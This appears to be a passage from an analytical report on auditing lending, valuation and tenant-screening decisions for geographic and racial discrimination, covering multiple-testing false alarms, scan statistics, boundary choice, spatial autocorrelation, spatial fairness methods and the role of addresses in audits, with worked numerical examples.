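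Testing many areas also produces false alarms. If an auditor tests 1,000 zip codes at the 5 percent level, about 50 will look suspicious even if the lender treats everyone equally. The auditor can reduce the chance of even one false alarm to about 5 percent by requiring stronger evidence for each zip code, but this raises the number of applicants needed per group from 290 to about 890.

Some existing fairness methods do not work with so many places. Saxena and colleagues give the example of a technique that compresses a data file into fewer columns while protecting an attribute. If the attribute has k possible values, the compressed file needs k + 1 columns. Two groups require only three columns, but 1,000 zip codes would require 1,001, which is more than many lenders' files contain before compression.

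The simplest remedy is to pool areas. The Medical College of Wisconsin's *Breast Cancer, Race and Place Project* estimates bias in mortgage lending with adaptive spatial filters, which are circles on a map that widen until each contains enough applications. In the example, a circle would have to cover about 23 zip codes to include 290 applicants from each group. A circle that size might catch a lender that avoids half a city. But if a lender treats one group 10 points worse in only one of those zip codes, the gap across the circle is about 0.4 points, and the auditor will miss it.

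Sacharidis and colleagues use a scan statistic, a method that epidemiologists developed to find clusters of disease. The auditor examines many overlapping areas and asks of each one how much better the decisions fit if the area has its own approval rate:

score(area) = likelihood with separate rates inside and outside / likelihood with one rate everywhere

The auditor then takes the highest score on the map and checks whether chance could have produced it. A computer keeps every applicant's location fixed, randomly assigns approvals at the overall rate, and searches the map again, repeating the whole process many times. Because each random map is searched in the same way as the real one, testing thousands of areas does not raise the risk of a false alarm.

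The scan found 59 cells, on a grid of 5,000, where Bank of America's approval rate differed significantly from the rate elsewhere. The top result was in northern California, where the bank had approved 84 percent of almost 8,000 applications, compared with 62 percent nationwide. An area with unusually high approval can rank first because the scan detects differences in either direction. The scan also does not account for race, income or credit history, and applicants there may simply have had better finances. Sacharidis and colleagues present such areas as leads for an auditor to investigate.

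Subgroup auditing searches for groups that the auditor did not list in advance, such as lower-income Black applicants in several adjoining zip codes. A common version multiplies each subgroup's share of all applicants by the difference between its approval rate and the overall rate. A subgroup with a fifth of all applicants and an approval rate 5 points below the overall rate would score 1 point. A single zip code with a thousandth of applicants and a rate 50 points below would score 0.05. Weighting by size keeps the auditor from flagging groups too small to judge, but it also leads the auditor to ignore small places, however badly the lender treats them.

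### Where to draw the boundaries

An auditor who pools areas has to decide which ones to combine. Suppose a city has four districts with equal numbers of applicants:

| | West | East |
|---|---|---|
| Upper half | 90% approved | 50% approved |
| Lower half | 90% approved | 50% approved |

If the auditor combines the districts in each row, both zones have an approval rate of 70 percent and the lender seems to treat them alike. If the auditor combines the districts in each column, the rates are 90 and 50 percent, even though the lender's decisions are the same. Results for areas change with their boundaries and size, which geographers call the modifiable areal unit problem. If the whole city is one zone, the auditor can't find any difference between areas.

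The choice of map could determine whether a lender has broken the law. If the law required equal approval rates in every zone, the lender would comply on the first map, but on the second it would have to change its approval rate by 20 points in each zone. Saxena and colleagues warn that a system may look fair by census tract and unfair by zip code. They recommend testing several plausible sets of boundaries and reporting all the results, but a regulator would still have to decide what to do when the results differ. Fixing the geographic unit by statute, as Michigan did for its mortgage law, stops lenders and plaintiffs from choosing a map after they have seen the data, but a lender could still treat blocks within a tract differently.

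Xie, He and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness by "Where"*, average over many maps instead. They divide a region into grids of different shapes and measure how much a model's accuracy varies between the cells of each grid. During training, they give more weight to cells where the model does worse than expected. They tested this on a model that identifies crops from satellite images of California's Central Valley. Its overall score barely changed (0.573 versus 0.572), while the differences between cells, added up over 24 grids, shrank by about 21 percent. Training with a single grid reduced the differences mainly on that grid.

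Averaging over maps does not solve the problem of small numbers, as Sacharidis and colleagues showed with invented data. They took 10,000 unevenly spread locations in Florida and gave each a 50 percent chance of approval. They also made an evenly spread set in which the left half had twice as many approvals as the right. The random decisions scored as less fair on Xie and colleagues' measure (0.0522, compared with 0.0431, where lower is fairer). In thinly populated cells, a few decisions can easily all go the same way by chance.

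In the Bank of America data, one of the cells that this measure ranked as most suspicious was in Iowa and contained five applications, all of them refused. The bank refused 38 percent of applications overall, so by chance it would refuse all five applications in about eight of every 1,000 cells of that size.

### Neighbors resemble one another

Standard statistical tests treat every applicant as a separate piece of evidence. But people who live near each other often have similar jobs and houses, so they tend to get similar decisions for reasons unrelated to discrimination. Statisticians call this spatial autocorrelation.

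Suppose an auditor compares 25 mostly white neighborhoods with 25 mostly Black ones and has 20 applicants from each. If the correlation between decisions for two people in the same neighborhood is 0.1, the 1,000 applicants are worth far fewer independent ones:

1,000 / (1 + 19 × 0.1) ≈ 345

A test that ignores this will give a false alarm about 25 percent of the time instead of 5 percent.

Collecting more data can make an audit that ignores geographic clustering more likely to flag a fair city. Jafta and colleagues simulated fair cities where outcomes clustered for legitimate reasons, such as local job markets. An audit that made no allowance for clustering wrongly flagged 11 percent of cities with 400 residents, 16.4 percent with 800 and 21.4 percent with 1,600. A larger sample makes chance overlap between these clusters and minority areas easier to detect, even though the overlap is not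 evidence of unfair treatment.

A single national limit on how much disparity a lender may show would also work badly. Jafta and colleagues picked two simulated cities to illustrate this:

| | Fair city | Unfair city |
|---|---|---|
| Measured disparity | 0.0468 | 0.0405 |
| Level that a fair system in that city would exceed only 5% of the time | 0.0508 | 0.0396 |
| Verdict using the city's own limit | Not flagged | Flagged |
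| Verdict using a limit of 0.0441 borrowed from other cities | Flagged | Not flagged |

The borrowed limit is wrong for both cities because even a fair system produces some disparity by chance, and the amount depends on who lives where. It wrongly flagged 21 percent of 500 fair cities with clustering, even when the auditor knew each area's true racial makeup. A regulator could standardize the procedure for setting limits, but each city would need its own limit.

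*Detecting Bias in the Presence of Spatial Autocorrelation* also proposes testing how strongly geography distorts the measurement and then filtering out the geographic pattern. This is sensible if the pattern is unrelated to discrimination, but redlining is also a geographic pattern, and filtering may remove some of the evidence of it. This loss can be large. In simulations by Jafta and colleagues, even with perfect knowledge of the cities' racial makeup, an audit caught 46.6 percent of unfair cities when it allowed for broad regional variation but only 14.6 percent when it allowed for finer local variation.

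### Whether equal treatment of places narrows racial gaps

Computer scientists have proposed several ways to treat location itself as the protected attribute. Shaham, Ghinita and Shahabi (2022), in *Models and Mechanisms for Spatial Data Fairness*, want scores to change gradually across a map. They replace a model's scores with a smooth curve that obeys this rule:

|score(x) − score(y)| ≤ c × |x − y|

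Here x and y are two applicants' distances from a reference point, on a scale from 0 to 1, and c sets how fast scores may change with distance. (A second version of the method uses map coordinates instead of distances.) Suppose two applicants on either side of a zip code boundary, at distances of 0.49 and 0.51, have scores of 0.8 and 0.3. With c set to 1, their scores may differ by at most 0.02, so the gap of 0.5 is too large.

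This removes sudden changes at a boundary, such as a jump in insurance premiums from one street to the next. But with the same setting, scores can still fall gradually from 1 at one end of the map to 0 at the other. If a city's racial makeup also changes gradually across it, a lender could refuse nearly everyone on the mostly Black side without breaking the rule.

*Fair Spatial Indexing* (2023), by the same three researchers, redraws neighborhoods so that a model is about equally well calibrated in each, meaning its predictions match actual outcomes about equally closely. This would not help in the North and South example, where the blind model is already perfectly calibrated in each place, yet the lender approves 80 percent of group A and 20 percent of group B.

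A newer method, *PROMIS* (2025), adjusts a finished model's decisions without its training data. It minimizes a measure of spatial bias that is hard to manipulate by redrawing boundaries, while limiting changes in the model's performance. Its published summary reports less spatial bias on real data with little loss of performance, but gives no figures on race.

Reducing differences between places can narrow a racial gap without closing it. Suppose the lender in the example must make 500 loans in each place. It also starts to ask about family wealth, and in each place every A applicant looks safer than every B applicant. It would lend to 500 A applicants in North, and to 200 A and 300 B applicants in South. The difference between the places falls from 100 points to zero, but the gap between the groups falls only from 60 points to 40.

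There seems to be no good evidence that any of these methods narrows a racial gap in lending or renting. Xie and colleagues tested theirs on crops. Saxena and colleagues fault the 2022 paper by Shaham and colleagues, among others, for not checking the effect on protected groups, although Shahabi helped write both papers. They also criticize Sacharidis and colleagues, a little unfairly, since a scan is meant to find unequal treatment, not to reduce it. The *Legally-Compliant Spatial Fairness Framework* and Jafta and colleagues' *B-Fair* do account for race, but they too mainly measure the problem. A lender that wanted to adopt joint protection today would have better tools for testing its model than for fixing it.

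### The audit needs the address

Outside mortgage lending, auditors usually have to estimate applicants' race, partly from their addresses. If a law stopped lenders from handling addresses at all, auditors could no longer make that estimate. A card issuer could then use proxies for location without anyone being able to measure their racial effect.

Such a law would also conflict with existing regulation. *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), a study of how the financial industry tests for discrimination, lists four laws as the foundation of US fair lending regulation. Two of them, the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act and the Community Reinvestment Act, depend on knowing where loans go.

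Regulators also need location data for redlining cases, in which they compare lenders' applications by area. RATA Associates' *Regulatory News* describes one such case, in which the Justice Department announced a settlement on January 7, 2025, that required a lender to offer $1.75 million in loan subsidies in the Miami area.

A legislature can avoid this conflict by restricting how lenders make decisions while leaving them free to keep records. A bank already has to collect customers' addresses to verify their identities. It could store the addresses where its scoring model and loan officers cannot access them, and let a separate testing team or an outside auditor use them. Regulation B already treats race somewhat similarly, letting lenders collect data on race to test themselves but not to make decisions.

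Having to estimate race also makes the shortage of applicants worse. Suppose a lender approves 80 percent of group A and 70 percent of group B in both North and South. If the auditor labels everyone in North as A and everyone in South as B, and 80 percent of the labels are correct, the measured gap shrinks from 10 points to 6. The auditor then needs about 810 applicants with each label to detect the gap, instead of 290. Using surnames as well would make the labels more accurate, but some would still be wrong.

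Jafta and colleagues found a similar loss in their simulations. The practical version of their audit caught 22.4 percent of unfair cities. It would have caught 43.8 percent if it had used the true racial makeup of each area and the true effect of location on applicants' characteristics.

### Four decisions compared

Whether a company can do without location depends on what the address is for.

A mortgage lender must value a particular house and consider whether it may flood or burn, but it can score the borrower without an address and assess the property without the borrower's file. For natural hazards, data about the building are more useful than a zip code. Suppose a tenth of the houses in a zip code have expected flood losses of $2,000 a year and the rest have none. A price based on the zip code would add $200 a year to every owner's costs. A map that shows which houses are at risk is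 more accurate, and it probably carries less information about race.

Automated valuation, in which software estimates a home's price from property records and recent sales, depends most on location. The two identical houses are worth $300,000 in North and $200,000 in South, but software that ignored location would value both at about $250,000. A lender that finances 80 percent of the value would lend $200,000 on either house, which is the full price of the one in South. If the borrower in South defaulted after any fall in price, the lender would lose money. The owner in North could borrow $40,000 less than with a valuation that included location.

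A more realistic rule would let the software use location but not racial composition, and require its developer to compare its estimates with actual sale prices. If the estimates were 5 percent too low in mostly Black tracts and accurate elsewhere, the developer would know the software needed correcting. The comparison needs no data on individuals' race. However, it would not reveal a discount that buyers themselves apply because of who lives in a neighborhood.

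A card issuer or other unsecured lender needs an address to identify the applicant, check for fraud and determine which state's lending laws apply. None of these uses requires a credit score that depends on the neighborhood. The lender would also have to exclude local statistics such as the unemployment rate, and test whether its remaining inputs can predict the zip code. Data from an applicant's phone could also show where the person works and shops. Lettich and colleagues question the usual assumption that each person has one fixed location, and a rule that protected only the home address would not cover those places.

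Tenant screening companies use past addresses to find eviction records and contact previous landlords. They could send the results to the prospective landlord without the addresses. Some bias might remain, because court records are easier to search in some counties, and applicants from those counties could look worse.

Checking what landlords do is the bigger difficulty. To detect a drop in the rate of positive replies from 40 to 30 percent, a tester would need to send about 350 inquiries with each kind of address, or 700 in total, which is too many to send to one small landlord. Regulators could more easily test the screening companies, which process applications for many landlords, or combine test results from across a city.

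| Decision | Why the company needs location | Most feasible protection |
|---|---|---|
| Mortgage | To value the property and assess hazards | Score the borrower without location, use building-level data for the property, and check results by race |
| Unsecured loan | To verify identity, prevent fraud and apply state law | Ignore race and location in the decision, but keep addresses for audits |
| Tenant screening | To find records and contact past landlords | Send the landlord the results without addresses |
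| Automated valuation | To estimate the price | Use location but not racial composition, and compare errors across neighborhoods |

The literal version of joint protection can therefore work for unsecured loans and tenant screening, but not for property valuation or the part of a mortgage decision that depends on that valuation.

### Neighborhoods change

A lender that passes an audit may fail a later one without changing anything. Saxena and colleagues point out that gentrification, migration and new infrastructure alter who lives where, and recommend regular audits with clear triggers for human review.

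In the North and South example, suppose South becomes half A and half B, while the lender keeps its old model and still approves everyone in North and nobody in South. The approval rate falls from 80 to 62 percent for group A and rises from 20 to 29 percent for group B. The racial gap shrinks from 60 to 33 percentage points, although the lender treats every address as before. The old model also now overstates the overall risk in South, because it still predicts a 9.2 percent default rate when the rate for the new mix of residents would be 8 percent.

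Audits are likely to be least reliable in neighborhoods that are changing quickly, because new data arrive slowly. The Census Bureau's main survey averages five years of responses to produce figures for a tract, so an auditor who relies on those figures may be estimating applicants' race from the neighborhood's former makeup. It also takes years to learn whether borrowers will repay their loans.

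Frequent audits make false alarms more likely. If a regulator tests a fair lender every quarter at the 5 percent level, and each quarter's data are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in five years is about 64 percent. Requiring two failures in a row before taking action would reduce that chance to about 4 percent, but a lender that was discriminating could continue for at least another three months.
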